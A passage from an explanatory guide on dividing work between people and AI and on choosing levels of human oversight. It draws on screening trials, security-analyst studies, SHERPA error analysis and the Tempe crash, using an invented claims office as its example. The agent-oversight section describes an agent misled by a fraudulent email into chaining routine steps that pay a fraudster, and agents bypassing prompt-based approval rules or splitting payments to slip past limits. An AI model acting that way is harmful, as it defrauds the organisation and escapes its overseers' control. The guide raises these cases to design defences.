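The feasibility judgements also predate current models, so an organisation should not copy them. Some already looked doubtful when the paper appeared. One panel member said AI could not imitate human soft skills, yet the paper cites a study in which physicians rated ChatGPT's replies to patients as more empathetic than those of physicians. The argument for leaving patient contact to people may hold for longer, because it rests mainly on the value of human care.

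### A checklist for choosing

Irons and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, wanted a simpler method that people without human factors training could use. With their method, users choose between three modes. In automation, AI completes the task, including any decision. In augmentation, AI provides information or a recommendation and a person decides. In collaboration, the person and the AI exchange information repeatedly, and each exchange builds on the last.

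From their literature review, they derived 18 criteria in three groups:

- **The task:** whether it involves a decision, how many steps and sources of information it has, how much conditions change, how far its parts depend on each other, how much cases vary, how much information is missing, how well people understand cause and effect, and whether it needs knowledge that is hard to write down.
- **The workers:** whether they must stay aware of what is happening or keep their skills, whether they have too much work, whether mistakes have serious consequences, whether there are social or ethical reasons for a person to decide, and whether people value doing the task themselves.
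- **The reason for considering AI:** whether the organisation needs to do much more of the work, do it faster, maintain its accuracy or create something new.

An answer scores 0 points if it favours automation, 2 if it favours keeping a person involved and 4 if it favours collaboration. The researchers multiplied the scores for workload and serious consequences by three and those for ethical reasons and enjoyment by two, then added up all the scores.

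They tried this on nine tasks from protein crystallisation, genome annotation and the digitisation of biological collections. Photographing specimens had the lowest total score, 16, which made it a candidate for automation. Five tasks scored between 24 and 30 and seemed suited to augmentation. The other three scored 35 and seemed best suited to collaboration. One of these was choosing follow-up experiments when the first protein crystals were not good enough, a task in which even experts are very uncertain what will work.

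The totals look more precise than they are. Two researchers scored each task. They gave opposite answers in about 20% of cases and differed by less in another 15%. The researchers chose the weights themselves and did not test whether tasks went better in the recommended mode. They also found little existing guidance on when collaboration is better than augmentation.

Adding up the points can also hide a serious concern. The researchers judged photographing specimens to be high-stakes, but other answers kept the total low and the result still favoured automation. Irons and colleagues accept that an ethical reason might rule out automation whatever the total, and that the criteria may be more useful as a guide to what developers should investigate. The claims office could ask all 18 questions without adding up the answers, and base its decision on a single serious answer, such as the harm from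 wrongly refusing to repair someone's home.

### What workers want to hand over

Workers' preferences are only one item on that checklist, but they affect whether people will accept a new division of work. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks done on computers. After considering their job security and how much they enjoyed each task, the workers rated from one to five how much they would want AI to do it completely.

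The average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1% of the tasks. Strong preferences were rare, with 7.11% of tasks averaging four or more and 6.16% averaging two or less. The most common reason for favouring automation was to free up time for high-value work. Workers in the arts, design and media wanted to automate only 17.1% of their tasks.

Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts which tasks AI agents could do, and sorted the tasks into four zones:

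| | AI is capable | AI is not yet capable |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers want automation** | "Green light": a good candidate for AI | A research opportunity |
| **Workers don't want automation** | "Red light": proceed with caution | Low priority |

Workers' wishes correlated only weakly with the experts' ratings of capability (0.17), so an organisation can't infer one from the other. For 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

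The experts gave their ratings in early 2025, and tasks that were then beyond AI may since have moved into the "green light" or "red light" zone. Some of the workers surveyed may not have known what AI could do, and others may have hidden their views for fear of losing their jobs. A national average is also a poor guide to the views of 25 particular claims handlers, so the office would learn more by asking them the survey's question about each operation in its own record.

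### What security analysts asked for

Records of use can show how people divide work with AI when they have a choice. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, studied 45 analysts at the cybersecurity company eSentire, who investigate alerts to judge whether they indicate an attack. Over ten months, from May 2023 to March 2024, the analysts sent 3,090 queries to the language model GPT-4. They could use it as they liked, but were not allowed to enter confidential data.

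The analysts most often wanted help with computer commands, such as an explanation of what a command did (31% of queries). Another 22% of queries concerned writing or editing text, and 11% concerned code. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. In terms of the four functions, the analysts mostly used AI to analyse information and write up results, and made the decisions themselves.

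Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts seem to prefer evidence and context to recommendations. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), a news release about the trial, gives the same interpretation. However, the model had no access to the internet or to the company's internal systems, so it often lacked the information to give a useful verdict. The analysts may instead have avoided asking for verdicts because they knew this. The researchers also had no data on whether the model made decisions faster or more accurate, and a single analyst sent about 600 of the queries. The trial therefore shows how volunteers used a limited tool, but not whether their division of the work was the best one. CSIRO plans a further study with two years of data.

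*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports similar findings from interviews with 25 other security practitioners. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as reporting, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents.

Even reporting may need a person's knowledge. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an earlier study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written by AI alone often left out critical details or contained errors. Summaries that analysts and AI wrote together could be easier to read and take the analysts less effort.

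### A division for the claims office

For a water-damage claim, the invented office might divide the work like this:

- The system collects the documents and earlier claims, and shows the handler what is missing.
- The system compares the repair estimate with the price list and deducts the customer's share of the loss, since mistakes here are rare and cheap.
- The handler makes any phone calls and judges the cause of the damage if the photographs leave doubt. They can enter what they learn and have the system reassess the claim.
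- The system proposes a decision and shows the evidence for it. The handler makes the decision.
- The system drafts the letter. The handler adds any reasons that came from a phone call or from their own reading of the photographs, because the system would otherwise leave them out.

The easiest tasks to hand over would save less time than the harder ones. Setting the amount and issuing the decision take three of the 12 minutes, so automating both completely would save a quarter of the time, or 50 hours a day. Checking the cover and testing the customer's account take seven minutes. The office can save much more on these tasks, but only by relying on the system for the judgements its handlers find hardest.

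## Choosing how closely people oversee each task

In the division of work above, a handler decides every claim, which is the closest form of oversight but not necessarily the best. The office could require approval of each proposal, let the system settle some claims while a person monitors it and can intervene, or keep AI out of certain decisions. *Working with agents*, a guide from the software company GitLab, advises organisations to choose deliberately, because people under time pressure tend to stop doing any review that the workflow doesn't require.

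### Five tests

Severity is how much harm one wrong output can do. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* plots severity against the probability of harm in a two-by-two matrix. In the framework's example, an online shop can recommend food without human intervention because a poor recommendation does little harm and the customer decides whether to buy. At the claims office, wrongly refusing to repair someone's home is far more serious than slightly overpaying for a windscreen.

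Reversibility is whether the organisation can undo a mistake. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can easily reschedule, with one that emails people outside the organisation. Someone must also notice the mistake before the organisation can undo it. A customer may complain if the office wrongly refuses their claim, but probably won't if it overpays them.

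Time to act is the interval between the output and its effect. A person needs enough time to notice a problem, understand it and stop it. PDPC considers this unfeasible in high-speed financial trading. An organisation can sometimes create the time. For example, the claims office could hold every payment until the next day.

Whether the organisation has enough people depends on the number of cases. Spending three minutes on each of 1,000 claims a day takes 50 hours, the full working day of more than six handlers. If the office assigned only three handlers, they would have to approve most proposals unread.

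The last test is whether a person can see that an output is wrong. A handler can compare a proposed payment with the price list, but can't tell by looking at a fraud score whether it is right. GitLab recommends widening an agent's autonomy only as far as people can verify its work. If reviewers can't recognise errors, requiring their approval doesn't prevent those errors.

| Answers to the tests | Choice | At the claims office |
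|---|---|---|
| A mistake is serious or hard to undo, but people can recognise it and have the time and staff to check | Approve each output | Refusing a large water-damage claim |
| A mistake is minor or easy to undo, and someone would notice it in time | Monitor, with power to intervene | Settling a broken-windscreen claim |
| A mistake is serious and hard to undo, people can't recognise it or act in time, and no other evidence shows that the system is reliable enough | Don't use AI | Refusing a claim as fraudulent because of a score |

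PDPC gives driverless vehicles as an example of AI whose decisions people can't practically approve one by one, and treats this as a factor in how much human involvement to require. When such approval is impractical, the organisation must still choose between monitoring the AI and not using it, based on how severe and reversible the possible harm is. For safety-critical systems, PDPC recommends that a person be able to take control or, where that isn't possible, shut the system down safely.

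The table includes the condition about other evidence because testing a system on many cases can sometimes replace checking each one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which a system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its readings. The system detected 87.2% of the people who had the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not (its specificity). Both figures met targets set in advance.

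IMDA describes how the software company Dayos applied similar tests to its own IT requests, scoring each type on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. For the lowest-risk 60%, such as password resets, an agent acts once the user confirms its proposal, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the repair. Dayos doesn't use the agent for the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

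The case study reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licence fees, but no error rates. One of its classifications looks too lenient. Dayos puts requests for access to systems in the lowest tier because it considers them fully reversible. The company can withdraw access in a moment, but someone who received it by mistake could copy confidential files before the next audit. The reversibility test should therefore cover the consequences of an action as well as the action.

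### Overseeing an agent's whole sequence

AI agents make the tests harder to apply because an agent takes many steps towards one result. Suppose the claims office lets an agent manage claims from start to finish. The agent reads an email that appears to come from a customer, changes the customer's bank details, reopens a closed claim and pays a further sum within its limit. Each step is routine, and a handler who approved them one at a time might see nothing wrong. But if a fraudster wrote the email, the four steps together have sent the office's money to the fraudster.

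Unintentional errors can build up in the same way. In an example from IMDA, an agent makes up an inventory figure, and later steps then order far too much or too little stock.

The office should therefore apply the tests to the whole sequence of steps. It needs to know the worst result the agent's permissions allow, the last point at which a person could prevent it, and whether that person would see enough of the earlier steps to recognise the problem. In the example, approval should come just before the payment. The handler must see that the bank details changed that morning, because the amount alone would look normal.

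IMDA recommends requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. It also advises keeping approval requests short. A short request can leave out an earlier step that matters, so it should list any changes that affect the decision, even if it omits the full log.

CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese company Tencent, shows the limits of approving actions individually. By default it can read files without permission, but needs approval to edit them, run commands or contact other computers. A user can permanently approve a type of command for a project, though CodeBuddy can ask again if a similar command later includes a suspicious addition. This can catch an altered command, but it may not stop a harmful combination of permitted actions, such as reading a file of passwords and then sending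 its contents to an approved address.

People can also approve limits for the whole sequence in advance. At Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, the human resources director authorises each monthly payroll run before an agent starts it. The authorisation specifies which employees' records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside these limits. A limit on the total is useful because an agent with only a limit on each payment could split a large sum into several small ones, but it would not stop the agent from paying the wrong people within the total.

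People can't watch every step of a fast agent, and constant requests for approval encourage them to approve without thinking. IMDA therefore recommends software that detects unusual sequences of actions and alerts someone, and a rule that blocks an action needing approval if no approver is available. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, it also recommends enforcing approval through the surrounding system where possible, rather than through an instruction in the agent's prompt, which the agent may bypass or "forget".

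### When review beats the old process

If the tests favour approval, the office still has to find out whether approved decisions would be at least as accurate as its handlers' unaided ones. Four rates determine this:

- *e* is the AI error rate, the share of the system's proposals that are wrong.
- *c* is the catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that reviewers detect and correct.
- *f* is the false override rate, the share of correct proposals that reviewers wrongly change.
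- *h* is the error rate of people working without AI.

Mistakes can reach customers in two ways. Reviewers miss some wrong proposals, which make up a share *e*(1 − *c*) of all claims. They also spoil some correct proposals, which make up a share (1 − *e*)*f*. Review is at least as accurate as the old process if the two together are no larger than the unaided error rate:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f* ≤ *h*

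Rearranging this gives the lowest catch rate that is good enough:

*c* ≥ [*e* + (1 − *e*)*f* − *h*] / *e*

At the invented claims office, *e* is 4% and *h* is 3%. If reviewers spoil 1% of correct proposals, the break-even catch rate is (0.04 + 0.0096 − 0.03) / 0.04, or 49%. Reviewers would have to correct about 20 of the 40 wrong proposals each day to break even, compared with ten if they never spoiled a correct one.

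The result is very sensitive to false overrides. If reviewers wrongly override 2% of correct proposals, they must catch 73% of the wrong ones to match the old process, and at 3% they must catch 97%. Above about 3.1%, even reviewers who caught every wrong proposal would do worse than the old process, because false overrides alone would spoil more than 30 claims a day. Urging reviewers to be more suspicious may therefore make an office's decisions worse.

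The formula assumes that reviewers who notice a wrong proposal replace it with the right decision, and that the office measured all four rates on the same mix of claims. It also counts every mistake equally. Since a wrongly refused home repair matters more than a small overpayment, the office should calculate separately for refusals or weight mistakes by their seriousness.

### Reviewing every claim or only the doubtful ones

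The office is considering two designs. In one, handlers spend three minutes on every claim. In the other, they spend the full 12 minutes on the 200 claims where the system's confidence is lowest, and the system settles the other 800 under monitoring. If 16% of the proposals for the 200 claims are wrong, compared with 1% for the other 800, there are 32 wrong proposals in the first group and eight in the second, the same total of 40 a day. Reviewers catch 60% of wrong proposals in the short review and 80% in the long one, and spoil 1% of correct ones in both.

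| Per day | Three-minute review of all 1,000 claims | Full review of the 200 doubtful claims |
|---|---|---|
| Handlers' time | 50 hours | 40 hours |
| Wrong proposals that reviewers miss | 16 | 6.4 |
| Correct proposals that reviewers spoil | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| Wrong proposals that nobody reviews | 0 | 8 |
| Mistakes left | 25.6 | 16.1 |

Both designs improve on the old process, which left 30 mistakes and took 200 hours, but selective review leaves fewer mistakes and takes less time than the other design. Its higher catch rate explains only part of the difference in mistakes. If reviewers caught 60% in both designs, selective review would leave 22.5 mistakes, still fewer than the other design's 25.6.

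Most of the rest comes from not reviewing the 800 confident claims. Reviewing each one for three minutes would take 40 hours. Handlers would correct about five of the eight wrong proposals but spoil about eight of the 792 correct ones, so the review would increase the number of mistakes. They would have to catch 99% of the wrong proposals just to offset the errors they introduced.

The comparison depends above all on the assumption that wrong proposals are concentrated among those the system is least confident about. The confidence figures themselves needn't be accurate. If confidence were unrelated to error, the 200 claims would contain only eight of the 40 wrong proposals, and selective review would leave about 35.5 mistakes, more than handlers make without AI. Selective review matches the old process only if the 200 claims contain at least 15 of the wrong proposals, and it matches the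 three-minute review only if they contain at least 21.

The 80% catch rate may be optimistic, because the doubtful claims may be difficult for people too, and reviewers may catch less as they get used to a system that is usually right. If the system gets worse at handling the 800 claims, nobody will notice unless the office audits a sample. The severity test still applies, so the office might require a handler's approval for every refusal, however confident the system is.

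### Seventeen ways to read a mammogram

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence on these designs. In many programmes, two people independently read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Another reader or a group settles disagreements. An AI system can take over some of these readings, add another, or do both.

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, compared 17 such workflows in the GEMINI study, at a health service in north-east Scotland. Every woman received the usual double reading, and a commercial AI system, Mia, assessed her images at the same time. The readers could not see its opinion.

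In the live part of the study, two or three senior readers did an extra review whenever the AI recommended recall and the usual process did not. This happened for 1,345 of 10,889 women. The senior readers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 the usual process had found. They dismissed the other AI recommendations, most often because a comparison with earlier mammograms showed no notable change. About 90% of the extra reviews took a minute or less.

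The researchers then used the stored AI opinions to simulate 17 workflows in which the AI replaced the second reader for some women. The table compares four of these workflows with the usual double reading.

| Workflow | Cancers found | Women recalled | Readings by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as an additional reader (live) | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| AI as second reader if it and the first reader both favour no recall (simulated) | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
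| The two workflows above combined, which was the study's main workflow (part live, part simulated) | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |
| AI as second reader whenever it agrees with the first reader (simulated) | One fewer | −5.8% | −44% |

The results support choosing a workflow to suit a clinic's needs. A clinic with enough staff might use the AI as an additional reader to find more cancers, while one with too few might use it to replace some second readings. Three other combinations did better than double reading on every measure tested, finding 8.5% to 9.4% more cancers with 33% to 36% fewer readings.

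The 31% saving assumes that one person reviews each case the AI flags, but in the study two or three did. The saving would be 25% with two reviewers and 19% with three. De Vries and colleagues counted readings rather than minutes. They note that simulation can't fully show how readers would behave if they knew the AI was replacing a colleague.

The study also shows how much work can fall outside an AI workflow. A fault in old software logged mammographers out after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the AI never received the images of 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible. The system also did not read 1,260 examinations because they fell outside its intended use. Two people still read the women's images, but a clinic that had already reassigned its second readers would have had to find replacements quickly. If the claims system could not process 10% of claims, handlers would have up to 20 more hours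 of work a day.

The reported savings apply only to women whose images the AI could read. If the excluded 10% still needed two readers, a 31% saving would fall to about 28% overall. The study covered one AI system in one region. Some of its authors worked for the system's maker, although the company had no access to the workspace where the university and health service team did the analysis. The researchers also lacked the three years of follow-up needed to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round is due.

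### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial did count them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, with AI marks to help them. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations went to a single reader.

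According to Sánchez's summary, radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and did 44% less reading. Because the trial used the workflow in practice, these figures include any effect of the AI on the radiologists' behaviour, which GEMINI's simulations could not fully capture.

A workflow that saved time by missing dangerous cancers would produce more interval cancers, so their rate is an important check. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93 women and describes the difference as a 12% reduction.

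The difference could easily be due to chance. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI workflow as no worse if the data ruled out an increase of 20% or more, and the result narrowly met that standard. Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues (2026), in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, call the reduction non-significant.

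Screening with AI had higher sensitivity, detecting 80.5% of cancers compared with 73.8% without it, a difference that is less likely to be due to chance. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. None of the trial's three main analyses measured overdiagnosis (detecting cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced. Jessie Gommers says in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* that the results do not support replacing health professionals with AI. An Italian guideline panel nevertheless suggests using AI to decide whether each mammogram needs one reader or two. In November 2026, England launched a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches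 world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

Results from one workflow don't automatically apply to another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines MASAI with two other studies to calculate an average effect on detection, but advises readers not to use that average because the studies addressed different questions. In one study, AI replaced one of two radiologists, while in another it assisted a single reader.

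### Mistakes among the confident cases

MASAI and GEMINI support giving less human attention to cases that an AI system rates as safe. They don't directly support the claims office's selective design, because at least one person read every mammogram in both studies, whereas 800 of the office's claims would get no human review.

In a German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) examined a system that labelled examinations "normal" when it considered them highly unsuspicious. Radiologists still read these examinations. In the AI group, they found 20 of the group's 1,679 cancers among the 154,891 examinations labelled normal.

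Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% when radiologists read everything, and recalls would have fallen by 15%. This suggests that the system's confidence was a good guide to the cancers radiologists could find. It provides little information about cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, since these were not counted. Radiologists also chose when to use the AI, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustment instead of random assignment.

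One mammography system's ranking worked much better for cancers that people had found at screening than for interval cancers, which people had missed and which were diagnosed before the next screening. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the older version of the system gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. The newer version raised the first figure to 93.5%, but the second stayed almost the same, at 44.5%. Some interval cancers may have been impossible to see at screening.

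The claims office could have the same problem. Both the handlers and the system might mistake a slow leak for a burst pipe, and the system might do so with high confidence. Before letting the system settle any claims, the office can run it in the background, as GEMINI did, and count how many of its wrong proposals are among the 200 with the lowest confidence. Experienced handlers would have to decide a sample of claims again, independently and with more time, because comparing the system's proposals with the original decisions would miss the mistakes that the handler and the system had both made.

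## Predicting how the new workflow can fail

The claims office has now planned who does each task and how closely people oversee it. Before anyone relies on the plan, someone should work out how each step could go wrong. The Energy Institute advises organisations to check whether their risk assessments have considered how a new technology might change the way people work, and what else people might use it for. An assessment limited to the AI system's errors would miss these changes and other uses.

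### Redrawing the work with AI as an actor

The analyst adds the AI system to the hierarchical task analysis of the old work. Human Reliability gives an industrial example. In the old version, an operator checks a reading and adjusts a valve, and a supervisor approves the change. In the new version, the AI system monitors the reading and alerts the operator, who reviews its recommendation and confirms or overrides it. The system adjusts the valve, the operator monitors the result, and the supervisor reviews the system's log and approves. The task now has seven steps instead of three. People do four of them but no longer adjust the valve.

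For each step, the new analysis should state who acts, who is told and who can stop it. This is how it might look for a water-damage claim at the invented office, if a handler decides every claim:

| Step | Who acts | Who is told | Who can stop or correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect and summarise the documents | System | Handler | Handler, by opening the originals |
| 2. Propose a decision | System | Handler | Handler |
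| 3. Check the proposal against the photographs and decide | Handler | System | A manager, until the payment goes out the next day |
| 4. Refer a doubtful claim to a senior handler | Handler | Senior handler, by email | Nobody |
| 5. Send the letter and pay | System | Customer | A manager, until the next day |

The table already shows a weakness in step 4. Once the handler has sent the email, nobody is responsible for making sure that the senior handler has seen it.

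### SHERPA step by step

The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), which David Embrey introduced in 1986, is a structured way to find such weaknesses. It began in the nuclear and petrochemical industries, according to *Using SHERPA to predict design-induced error on the flight deck*, which evaluated it for aircraft. The analyst takes each step at the lowest level of the task analysis and does the following:

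1. Classify the step as action, retrieval, checking, selection or communication.
2. Go through the standard errors for that type and keep those that someone who knows the work considers credible.
3. Describe the consequence of each error.
4. Note any later step at which someone could recover from it.
5. Rate its likelihood as low, medium or high.
6. Rate its severity in the same way.
7. Propose a remedy.

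| Type of step | Standard errors |
|---|---|
| Action | Omitted, incomplete, mistimed, too long or short, too much or little, misaligned, in the wrong direction, the wrong action, or on the wrong object |
| Retrieval | Information not obtained, wrong or incomplete |
| Checking | Omitted, incomplete, mistimed, the wrong check, or on the wrong object |
| Selection | Omitted or wrong |
| Communication | Information not communicated, wrong or incomplete |

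*Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies* (Ashour, Phipps and Ashcroft, 2022) gives an idea of the effort involved. The researchers observed work at three English pharmacies for 12 hours in total and drew up a task analysis. Seven experienced pharmacists corrected the analysis, then applied SHERPA in three group sessions of about an hour or more each. They identified 88 possible errors. The most common type was an omitted check, with 19 examples.

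The final check of the medicines accounted for 28 of the 88. For most of these, the pharmacists could not name a later step that would correct the error. A last check therefore deserves particular attention, even if its purpose is to catch other people's mistakes.

Ashour and colleagues also graded the 35 proposed remedies on a US Department of Veterans Affairs scale that ranks a remedy higher the less it relies on human behaviour. They rated 16 as weak, 14 as intermediate and five as strong. An office should grade its own remedies too, because it is easy to suggest a poster or more training for every error.

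SHERPA's standard error types also fit many AI failures. A false statement in a summary, for example, counts as "wrong information communicated". But the likelihood rating needs more care, because a handler who misreads an exclusion gets one claim wrong, while a system with an outdated price list could get hundreds wrong in a day. The analyst should record how many cases one fault could affect. Human Reliability suggests also looking for failures in how people and AI interact, such as people misunderstanding what the system is doing or finding ways around its safeguards.

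### Three rows for the claims office

The ratings below are invented, like the office.

| Step and type | Error and consequence | Recovery | Likelihood | Severity | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System summarises the documents (communication) | Wrong information: the summary says the leak lasted months, but the customer wrote that it began yesterday. The handler refuses a valid claim. | The handler reads the form, or the customer complains | Medium | High | Show the customer's own words about the cause beside the summary |
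| Handler compares the proposal with the photographs (checking) | Check omitted: the handler has 15 claims left at the end of the day and approves them unread. Wrong proposals take effect. | A manager stops the payment, but only if something prompts them to look | High | High | Carry unread claims over to the next day without penalising the handler |
| Handler refers a claim to a senior handler (communication) | Information not communicated: the senior handler is on leave. The customer waits in a damaged house. | The customer phones to ask what has happened | Medium | High | Keep the claim on the sender's list until someone accepts it, and alert a deputy after four hours |

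The first error is hard to spot because the summary reads well and a leak lasting months is plausible. Human Reliability describes a similar case that its consultant had heard about, in which an AI system searched incident reports and returned hundreds of "glass-related" incidents. The reports only mentioned equipment with glass parts. A summary that gave only the total would have hidden the mistake.

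The remedy for the second row means that customers wait longer or the office pays for more handlers. A reminder to check carefully would be cheaper, but the handler already knows to look at the photographs. The third remedy is the strongest because it doesn't rely on the sender remembering the claim, though it still needs a deputy who is at work.

### Handover and partial failure

For each possible handover, the analyst should estimate how long the person needs to take over, preferably by timing people in a rehearsal, and compare that with the time available. If the person needs more time than is available, the plan needs an earlier warning or a way for the system to stop safely by itself.

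The person also needs to know what the system has done, what it has left unfinished and why it stopped. A handler who takes over a half-processed claim must be able to see whether the system has already asked the customer for photographs or paid for emergency repairs, so that the office doesn't do either twice.

A partial failure can be harder to notice than a complete one. Human Reliability recommends asking whether such a failure would be obvious and whether people could continue safely. Suppose the claims system loses its connection to the record of earlier claims but continues to propose decisions. If the screen shows "no earlier claims" both when the search finds nothing and when the search fails, the handler can't tell which has happened. The system should show that the search failed and propose no decision until the connection returns.

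If the whole system is down, the handlers must decide claims unaided again, which takes 12 minutes each. If the office has kept only ten of its 25 handlers on claims, they can decide 400 a day, and every day without the system adds 600 to the backlog. Once the system is working again, reviewing each new claim for three minutes takes 50 of the ten handlers' 80 working hours a day. The remaining 30 hours are just enough to review the backlog from one day's failure, so a week's failure takes another week to clear.

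A fallback plan should settle in advance:

- who declares that the system is down, and who decides that it is safe to use again
- how handlers get the forms, policies and price list without it
- which claims come first, such as those from people who can't live in their homes
- which former handlers the office can call back, and whether they can still decide a claim unaided

### A test case: the death in Tempe

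On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor it. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on its investigation, gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. Records showed that the phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

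Uber originally put two people in each vehicle. One watched the road, ready to take over, while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017 Uber gave both jobs to one person, after fitting a tablet that made it easier to record events. Uber said the change allowed it to run more test vehicles. The remaining operator had to monitor the road and the system, keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, record events on the tablet, and take over in an emergency.

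The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it discarded the record of her movement each time it changed its classification of her. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. To guard against false alarms, it then delayed braking for one second without alerting the operator.

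The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Earlier in the trip, the operator had taken three seconds to respond to an alert that the system was disengaging. The handover could therefore work only if she saw the pedestrian without the system's help. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and begin to respond.

These are some of the rows that SHERPA could have produced for the single-operator plan:

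| Step and type | Error | Recovery under the plan | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator watches the road (checking) | Omitted | No second operator, and the carmaker's emergency braking is off | Restore both, and monitor the operator's gaze live |
| Operator records an event on the tablet (action) | Mistimed: the operator looks away as a hazard appears | The same | Give this task to a second person |
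| System warns of an emergency (communication) | Not communicated during the one-second delay | The operator notices unaided | Warn and brake at once |
| Supervisor reviews video of the operator (checking) | Omitted | A colleague reports the operator | Review video on a fixed schedule |
| Managers assess the move to one operator (checking) | Incomplete: nobody asks what the second person prevents | None | Require approval from a dedicated safety manager |

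Uber had good reason to rate the first error as likely. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Yet supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed video from the operator-facing cameras, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

The recovery column shows how much protection Uber had removed. Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking because their radar could interfere with Uber's and the brakes couldn't prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

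The last two rows correspond to NTSB's findings about the organisation. Uber's test division had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations had the safety manager's duties but no experience in safety management. NTSB concluded that an inadequate safety culture had contributed to the crash. Afterwards, Uber restored the second operator and Volvo's emergency braking, ended the one-second delay, and installed cameras that alert both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

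These rows are easy to write in hindsight, so they don't prove that an analyst in 2017 would have thought of them or that Uber would have acted on them. The first three follow directly from the tasks in the vehicle. The other two appear only if the task analysis includes the work of supervisors and managers, which an analyst studying "how to operate the test vehicle" could easily leave out.

### What SHERPA can miss

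Other methods are better at tracing failures through an organisation. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues compared eight accident-analysis methods, not including SHERPA, on the Tempe crash. Only two covered every level from equipment to government policy. They recommended one of these, AcciMap, which links the decisions and actions of everyone involved. In *Actor Map and AcciMap*, Stanton and Salmon used it to shift attention from the driver and pedestrian to the wider influences on the crash. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* likewise argues for studying failures of whole systems instead of individual errors.

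Some evidence suggests that SHERPA predicts errors better than unstructured judgement. In *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber had students predict the mistakes people would make when buying chocolate from a vending machine, then compared their predictions with nine types of error seen in 75 real purchases. The 36 students who used SHERPA, after an hour's training, correctly predicted more of the errors than 36 who had only general training in human error. The SHERPA users also predicted more errors that never occurred than a group using another structured method. Buying from a vending machine is a short, familiar task, so the result is weak evidence of how well SHERPA would predict errors in a new AI workflow.

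Stanton and Baber warn that analysts may differ in their predictions about the same task, and that one analyst's predictions may vary from day to day. The seven pharmacists agreed their ratings as a group, so their study can't show how much their individual ratings would have differed. Stanton and others studied four error-prediction methods and found that pooling predictions from several analysts and methods did better than three of the methods, each used alone, but not better than the fourth. At the claims office, two or three handlers could rate the errors separately before comparing their answers. Wide disagreement may mean they do the step differently.

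*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes THERP, a method from the nuclear industry that estimates the probability of each human error. An office introducing AI has little experience on which to base such estimates, so more precise numbers wouldn't necessarily help.

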